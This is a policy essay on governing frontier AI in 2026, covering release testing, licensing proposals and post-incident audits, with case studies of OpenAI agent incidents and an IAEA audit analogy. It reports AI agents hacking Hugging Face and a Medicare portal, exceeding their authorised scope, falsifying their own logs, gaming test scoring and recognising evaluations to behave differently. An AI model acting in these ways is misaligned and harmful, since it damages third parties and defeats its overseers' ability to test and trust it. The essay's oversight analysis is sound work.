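On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch how staff train and use a model in the months before release, which a 30-day test cannot do. But both promises are voluntary, and no law gives the evaluators power over a release. Their independence will depend on who pays them, whether the company can dismiss them, and whether they can publish a warning without its permission.

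The broadest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of fixing problems. The external auditor or evaluator assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in the Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. This assessment doesn't decide whether a particular model is safe to release, so a company with excellent monitoring could pass even if its product is dangerous.

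The Accord is also unenforceable. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise while their auditors checked different things. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the government's new Super Intelligence Force had given developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. The deadline makes it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but a company that missed it would probably face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

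### Two releases and a withdrawn pledge

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in the company's safety framework. It confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level. Two days later it began giving the model to selected organisations, and it planned to widen access within days.

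Britain's institute published its results on 28 September, 25 days after the rollout began. It had tested a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to, by tampering with software they relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3 percent of runs. Customers' versions had the filters, so these figures do not show how often the released product would do the same. Customers would still have wanted to know about such a strong tendency before connecting the model to their own systems.

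The institute tested the model before release, so OpenAI may have seen the results earlier, and the delay mattered mostly to everyone else. Giving the institute the right to publish a summary on the day of release would have removed the delay, and would have been much easier to agree on than a right to block the release.

The new American framework is very unlikely to have been applied in full, because thirty days of government access before 3 September would have had to begin on 4 August, the day officials presented the framework to the companies. CAISI could have tested Astra under its earlier agreement with OpenAI, but it had no more power to stop the release than the British institute did.

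The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. This is good evidence that a company's own tests can stop a profitable release, but weaker evidence that they usually will, because another incident would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and another of its agents had got past network restrictions on 20 September. Nobody outside OpenAI had the authority to overrule a decision to release the model.

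Anthropic's pledge to pause development shows how little a company's promise may bind it. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic pledged to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. The pledge had never forced a pause when Anthropic dropped it in a new version of the policy, effective from 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

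A condition about competitors is most likely to release Anthropic from its promise to pause during a close race, when every developer has the strongest reason to neglect safety. The change is still reasonable to argue for, because if one careful developer stops while the others continue, a less careful company may soon have the leading model. But this was equally true when Anthropic made the pledge, and a promise to pause is only needed when pausing would hurt the company.

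California's law would make such a change public but would not prevent it. A company that wanted to be believed could adopt a notice period, as in arms control, by promising that any weakening of its policy would take effect only after six months and would never apply to a model already in training. The promise would still be voluntary, but under it the company could not drop a safeguard in the same week that a test made it inconvenient.

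### What tests before release miss

The Astra result was fairly easy to find, because a model that misbehaves in 29.2 percent of runs has a 97 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten runs. Rare misbehaviour is much harder to find. If testers run a model 10,000 times and see no misbehaviour, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At a rate just below that limit, a popular model performing ten million tasks a day would misbehave about 3,000 times a day. Testers can improve their chances by looking for the situations most likely to cause misbehaviour, but they have to guess what those are.

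People also use models in ways that the testers did not consider. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, because what a model can do depends on its instructions, tools and surrounding systems. It adds that most organisations do not list possible misuses systematically. A complete list would soon become unmanageable anyway. With 20 tools to choose from, customers could connect a model to more than a million different combinations.

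A change of context can undermine a test even when the model stays the same. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, describe how the data a system receives may drift from the data used to test it, and how users change their behaviour in response to its answers. A customer may also combine several models that pass their own tests but fail when used together. Vadlamani and colleagues argue that developers and regulators should keep monitoring a system throughout its life, partly because competition pushes companies to release quickly and focus on scoring well in familiar tests.

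This suggests that a system should be tested again whenever its abilities change significantly, whatever the cause. Hernandez Delgado proposes a new review after substantial retraining. Connecting an unchanged model to a company's payment system could matter just as much, but the developer might not know that a customer had done it. The customer would then have to run the test, or the developer would have to limit which connections it allows.

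The most awkward problem is that a model may recognise a test. Hernandez Delgado cites experiments from 2024 in which capable models detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour. Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly, because that reasoning can omit the steps that reveal why the model acted. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP that oversight is becoming harder as models grow more powerful (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

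If a model misbehaved in 10 percent of real tasks but recognised nine out of ten tests and behaved perfectly in those, testers would measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 percent. If it recognised every test, they would measure zero, and running more tests would not help. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to reduce their emissions during official tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. Evaluators can likewise make tests harder to recognise by building them from records of real use, but few such records exist for a model with no real users yet.

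A failed test is therefore much stronger evidence than a passed one. If a model attacks outside targets in a realistic simulation, the developer has definite evidence of a problem. A pass shows only that the model behaved well in those conditions on those days, and only if it did not notice that it was being tested. Regulators should be more willing to stop a release because of a failed test than to relax later checks because of a passed one.

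Tests before release can also come too late, because a model can do harm while it is being tested. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in an evaluation. Requiring OpenAI to evaluate its models before release would not have prevented the attack, but a rule about how securely it had to contain them during the evaluation might have.

### Approving a training run

Some proposals would put the check earlier still, before the developer trains the model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how this could develop in stages. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run. Later they would submit a "safety case", as nuclear plant operators already do, arguing that the run would be acceptably safe and detailing the abilities they expected, their security and their testing plans. Eventually regulators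 might have to approve each run, as they do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. They would also decide whether to allow the model's release once they had independent test results. A company that refused to take part would not be allowed to accumulate enough advanced chips for such a run.

Belfield's main reason for approval before training is that people often discover what a model can do only after training it, and by then somebody may be able to steal it. It would also protect against harm from internal use and careless testing, which a check at release does not. But the regulator could not test a model that does not exist yet, so it would have to judge a forecast, and the developer would usually be better placed to make one.

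For this reason, approval before training would work best if it covered what inspectors can examine at that stage. They can check whether the weights will be secure, whether the test environment is isolated from the internet, and whether somebody has the authority to stop the run. The model's expected abilities could determine how strict these requirements are, and the release decision could wait for actual results.

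Belfield expected a few companies to start such runs once or twice a year, and relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations that would rise over time. As training becomes more efficient, the threshold may have to fall instead, and would then cover many more developers. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the proposal would be much weaker if progress no longer depended on enormous concentrations of chips.

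### Licensing a release

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed several ways to block a dangerous release. Hashim and colleagues compare three proposals, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones. Only the MONITOR Act would require a licence for every covered release. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalising what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the voluntary review may be harder to refuse than the executive order implies.

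The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act the model would stay unreleased, so a staff shortage at the regulator would delay every company. The American AI Security Act, introduced in November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations. But it could release the model if the government missed its deadline, so a staff shortage would let models through without a proper review.

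Anthropic's draft bill puts the largest burden on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. It would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

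Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale. The threshold can still be right, since the purpose is to act before such harm happens. But the government would have to prove a prediction in court, perhaps in a few days, using evidence held mainly by the company. If the weights were to be published, the government would have to win before the release. A judge is a valuable protection against a politically motivated ban. Allowing a temporary halt on weaker evidence, with a full hearing within two weeks, would keep that protection.

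If the regulator misses its deadline, the rules could also allow a partial release. The developer might be able to offer the model over a network to a limited number of customers, but have to wait for a decision before publishing the weights. The delay would then cost the company some sales but would not allow an irreversible release.

### The objections on speed and competition

Companies object most to the delay. An early draft of the June order allowed the government up to 90 days of access, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Even the 60-day maximum under the American AI Security Act is half the four-month lead that Epoch AI estimated closed models had over open ones in May 2026. A foreign competitor that faced no review could use that time to catch up.

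The real loss should be smaller, because reviewers can work while the company finishes its own tests. Updates are a more serious problem, because the American AI Security Act would require a new review after each substantial modification. A company that made ten such changes a year and waited 30 days for each would spend 300 days waiting. Reviewers could use a short set of fixed tests to decide which changes need a full review, as long as the company does not know the questions.

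The objection on competition is stronger against the current voluntary system than its supporters might expect. The system's threshold for covering a model is classified, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that companies want to know early whether a model under development is likely to be covered. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller developers are unhappy that only a handful of companies attended the briefing. The government also helps choose which partners get early access, and Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for the choice. A partner with a month's head start could gain a commercial advantage as well as a security one. Published criteria would help small companies without weakening the review.

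Supporters of licensing reply that it need not affect small companies. Belfield expects only five to ten companies to be able to afford the largest training runs, and thinks compliance would cost them a small fraction of what they already spend. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. This protects start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. The threshold should therefore depend partly on what the model can do, even though that is harder to measure than revenue. Anthropic also has an interest in where the threshold is set, because it competes with companies on both sides of it.

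Licensing also requires competent testers. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers, but few governments have that capacity either. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written with contributors from Chinese technology companies and several Western universities, recommends testing before deployment where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. It assessed 24 countries using public information and found that fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for controlling deployment. In the others, a licensing requirement might delay a system's release without ensuring that it is seriously tested.

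Any American licence will also need support from both parties. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Trump prefers self-policing, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in compulsory safety rules but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

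State governments may act first, as Lau and colleagues suggest. The three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in place, but Anthropic's draft would override some of them. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that senators were negotiating in September, which would also override some of these laws and would give Washington the power to block unsafe models. If Congress passed the Senate draft, states would lose the chance to require their own approval before release, and much would depend on how willing the federal government was to use its new power.

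## Audits after the event and how long they take

A regulator that cannot block a release, or never hears of one, can still have somebody examine what the system did. The auditor and the company first agree on which systems, dates and questions the audit covers. The company then has to preserve its records and give the auditor access. The auditor has to be independent enough for outsiders to believe the findings, and somebody needs the power to order a remedy. In practice, the company often controls several of these steps.

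### Six days inside OpenAI

After agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out their findings and the terms of their access.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

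For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of what individual agents did and wrote. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied more for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript behind each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Any audit could use this check if the auditor has a second record to sample from.

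The agents had falsified entries in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. METR found no larger falsification but could not rule it out. Auditors have to assume that AI agents may have altered their own logs, so a developer should keep at least one copy that its agents cannot access.

The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no sign that it lied, but was not confident that it would have caught a lie. A different developer's model would be a better choice, ideally an open-weight one on machines that the auditor controls.

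METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says that nothing important to the conclusions was removed except where the text notes it. METR also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. Any auditor who needs an invitation will feel this pressure. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026).

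### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its internal deployments, security and decision-making.

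AAL-1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more non-public information and rely less on company statements. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would change their conclusions.

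Suppose a company claims that it uses no model internally that is more dangerous than the one it sells. An auditor can't confirm this by testing only the product. If the auditor can also interview staff and see records of how the company allocates its computing power, they would probably notice a large secret project, unless the company had forged the records. To rule out forgery, the auditor would need independent evidence of what the company ran on its chips. Getting that evidence is an unsolved problem that treaty inspectors also face in data centres.

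The METR investigation is hard to place on this scale because it had unusually deep access to one incident but a scope much too narrow for AAL-2. AAL-2 may be enough for domestic regulation, where a court can punish a company for lying to its auditor. An agreement between rival states would need something closer to AAL-4, because no court can punish a government for lying.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and an extra review after every major release or serious incident. A yearly audit, like the one Illinois will require, provides only the occasional deep review.

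The proposal is weaker on who pays for audits. Brundage and colleagues would make auditors disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and require a waiting period before staff move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also say that alternatives to payment by the audited company urgently need exploring. While the audited company pays, an auditor who is too strict risks losing the client. A regulator could remove much of this pressure by assigning auditors and charging companies a fee.

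### What shows up only in use

Records of real use cover far more runs than any test before release, so they can show much rarer behaviour. If a model does something once in 100 million runs, the records of a billion runs should contain about ten cases. Finding them is still difficult, because a search tool that wrongly flags one harmless run in a million would produce about 1,000 false alarms alongside those ten.

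Vadlamani and colleagues treat auditing as a statistical problem in which the auditor keeps estimating the probability that a system is breaking a rule. Suppose an auditor samples 10,000 tasks a day from a system that commits a serious breach in one task in 100,000, and a new use triples that rate. Over 30 days, the expected number of breaches in the sample rises from three to nine. If the auditor raises an alarm at seven or more, there is about a 79 percent chance of detecting the change and about a 3 percent chance of a false alarm. Sampling ten times as many tasks a day would give the same chances in three days.

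People with different access also see different problems. Vadlamani and colleagues note that internal teams can inspect a model and its training, whereas outside researchers usually see only its answers. But users and researchers may notice failures that never occurred in controlled tests, so an audit after release should collect their complaints as well as the developer's logs.

The auditor also needs to know beforehand what counts as a violation. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending, it found that the tool wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. The developer replied that a given score was equally predictive for both groups. ProPublica and the developer reached opposite conclusions from the same data because they used different definitions of fairness. Companies and regulators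 could have the same argument about whether an agent "exceeded its authority" unless they agree on what the phrase means before the agent does something questionable.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The attack on Hugging Face came to light much faster than the other well-documented incident of 2026. In that incident, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer.

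| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Event** | 11–13 July | 18 June |
| **Discovery by the organisation affected** | By 13 July | None before OpenAI's notice |
| **Discovery by OpenAI** | 20 July | By 12 August |
| **OpenAI's notice to the organisation affected** | 20 July | 10 September |
| **Public disclosure** | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 24 September |
| **Independent report** | 26 August | Government inquiry announced on 24 September |

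OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack shows that the company had warnings much earlier. In late May an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days later, and four days after that the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

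Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), it reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose. It reported the attack to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies connected the events on 20 July by comparing evidence, because neither company's records had been enough on their own.

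In the Medicare case, 84 days passed between the access and the notice. OpenAI found the incident after about 55 days, during a review it began after the Hugging Face attack. That review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released in November. OpenAI emailed the notice 29 days after finding the incident.

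The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Officials confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about the incident four days later. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at first rated the incident as low-impact, which was accurate about the data but did not reflect why ministers would care.

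Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the public learned of the earliest events at least three months later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. A METR study in May covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which contributed its most capable internal models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the study documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

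One incident became public without the developer's help. In September outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on an almost abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how they rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history. OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The company had treated the episode as a research finding about misaligned behaviour rather than a security incident, so it did not follow the procedure it used for Hugging Face.

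### What the audits changed

OpenAI made its most urgent changes before any independent auditor arrived. It stopped the tests on 20 July, reported that the main family of models had been shut down by 23 July, and halted all training and use of the model most responsible for the attack on 25 July. METR's first visit began on 29 July. In August, OpenAI also paused part of its other training for two weeks. The discovery of the attack explains most of these changes, and OpenAI might have made them without an outside audit.

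The audit did more to explain the agents' behaviour. OpenAI describes them as cheating by looking for solutions online. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be looking for information on how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not solve the problem, and it would help more to remove impossible tasks and stop rewarding cheating. OpenAI's own review found that some of its training had rewarded such behaviour.

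OpenAI has promised more monitoring of its models' written reasoning, regular automated security tests and a central process for handling incidents. These plans were outside the scope of METR's report, so the report provides no assurance that they will work.

The most useful result of OpenAI's internal review may have been discovering the Medicare incident, which the Australian government had not detected and might never have found. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government closed the portal, moved the data to more secure systems, and opened an inquiry that will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The incident has strengthened the government's case for an AI safety law in 2027.

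American officials began several inquiries. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. A prosecutor with a subpoena, unlike METR, does not depend on the company's goodwill. Other states asked OpenAI to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In a letter published by Capitol Releases, another senator asked whether OpenAI had restricted what METR and Redwood could see.

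None of this could undo the harm at Hugging Face, where the agents had copied four private code repositories and obtained passwords and other credentials. But the agents went on to break into OpenAI's own systems, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI could probably have prevented that if it had recognised its own agents when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July.

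The direct harm in Australia was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and the government has since published the information the agent did see. The delay still mattered because anybody else could have found the weakness during the 89 days it remained open. OpenAI knew about it for the last 34 of those days.

### Which delays a duty could have shortened

The table below estimates how much time a few duties agreed in advance could have saved. The last column assumes that everyone complies and that the duties work reasonably well.

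| Delay | Actual days | Duty | Days with the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare: access to discovery | 55 | Keep logs and search them weekly | 7 |
| Medicare: discovery to notice | 29 | Notify those affected within 72 hours | 3 |
| Medicare: notice to closing the portal | 5 | Staff a contact point at all hours | 1 |
| Hugging Face: attribution to investigators' arrival | 9 | Admit investigators within two days | 2 |
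| Hugging Face: arrival to the full set of transcripts | 17 | Hand over an agreed list of records | 2 |

On these assumptions, the Medicare portal would have closed after 11 days instead of 89. The 55 days before discovery are the hardest to reduce. OpenAI already had the logs, so requiring it only to keep them would not have helped, and a weekly search might still have missed the incident. The 72-hour limit is more certain to help, and European law already sets one for reporting personal data breaches to regulators.

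Early access would have given investigators the full Hugging Face transcripts about 22 days sooner. This would not have helped Hugging Face, but other developers would have learned earlier what to look for in their own tests. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of causes to take weeks or months, so early access would shorten only part of the work. METR also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and search the training data. OpenAI had restricted access to the main model and did not let METR run it.

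A duty to notify would have made no difference at Hugging Face, because OpenAI told the company on the day it made the connection. A stricter rule about near misses could have prevented the attack. If OpenAI had needed an outside reviewer's agreement before resuming tests after the failure on 5 July, the agents would probably not have been running on 11 July.

US state laws do not clearly cover either kind of event. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of a "critical safety incident" that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

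When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since found that the agents falsified records, which makes the first condition easier to meet. The condition about catastrophe is still doubtful, and a developer can hardly assess it without the investigation that a report is supposed to start. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report unexpected or dangerous behaviour even when it has harmed nobody, and would include models that are not public. They would also let officials demand further evidence.

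One objection to early reporting is that the reports will often be wrong, and that publishing a weakness before somebody repairs it helps attackers. OpenAI gives security as a reason for the "Slow Track" in its disclosure framework of 16 September. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, incidents that affect a third party go on this track, for which OpenAI promises an initial public notice "as soon as possible". OpenAI intends to publish simpler cases within 6 or 12 business days.

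This is a good reason to delay publication, but not to delay telling the organisation that has to make the repair. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the incident. The first notice could go privately to those affected and to a regulator. The regulator would also see whether several companies were having the same problem, and a mistaken notice would matter much less if it were private.

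### Reconstructing South Africa's uranium

Under good conditions, an audit can reconstruct years of secret activity. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It declared its stock of highly enriched uranium to the IAEA that autumn. To check whether the declaration was complete, the agency had to establish how much the country had produced at a plant that had closed the year before.

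The inspectors used operating records and physical measurements. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235 and a much larger amount of waste, so

uranium-235 in the product = uranium-235 in the feed − uranium-235 in the waste

For example, 100 tonnes of natural uranium contains about 711 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant's 99.7 tonnes of waste is 0.46 percent uranium-235, the waste holds about 459 kilograms and the product should hold about 252. If the declared product contains only 200 kilograms, someone has to explain the missing 52. The method needs accurate measurements, because an error of 0.01 percentage points in the waste changes the estimate for the product by about 10 kilograms, which is 40 percent of the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb.

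The first calculations showed apparent discrepancies, and the inspectors continued their work. In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear bombs. The country then gave the IAEA wide access to former weapons sites and staff, and let it watch workers disable the shafts at an unused nuclear test site. In September 1993, nearly two years after the inspections began, the IAEA concluded that the plant's possible output was consistent with the declaration. The agency did not reach the broader conclusion that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010.

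The audit worked largely because South Africa wanted it to, since the government had given up its weapons and needed other countries to believe it. Officials had destroyed many bomb design documents, but the plant's production records survived. Inspectors could check those records against the uranium and the waste without relying on anybody's honesty.

AI developers could meet the condition on records most easily. They can keep training logs, code versions and copies of the model at different stages, and store duplicates with an outside custodian. OpenAI preserved the model behind the Hugging Face attack in restricted storage, so investigators could still examine it if the company agreed. Cooperation is less certain, because a developer accused of negligence may have more to lose from a thorough audit than South Africa did. The law can require the company to give investigators access, but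 they will still depend on staff to explain what the records mean.

Physical traces are the hardest condition to meet because a training run leaves no waste to measure. The nearest equivalents are other people's records, such as Hugging Face's event logs, the wiki's edit history or an electricity supplier's meter readings. A training run of 10²⁴ operations on the cluster of 10,000 H100s described earlier would use about 700 megawatt-hours. An auditor could compare that figure with the supplier's readings a year later, but the readings would show only how much electricity the site had used, not what the chips had computed.

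The IAEA could safely take two years because South Africa had already dismantled its bombs. A developer may still be running the model under audit, or may have given copies to others. Developers required to admit investigators should therefore also be required to restrict the model and secure every copy until the investigators report, as OpenAI chose to do in July.
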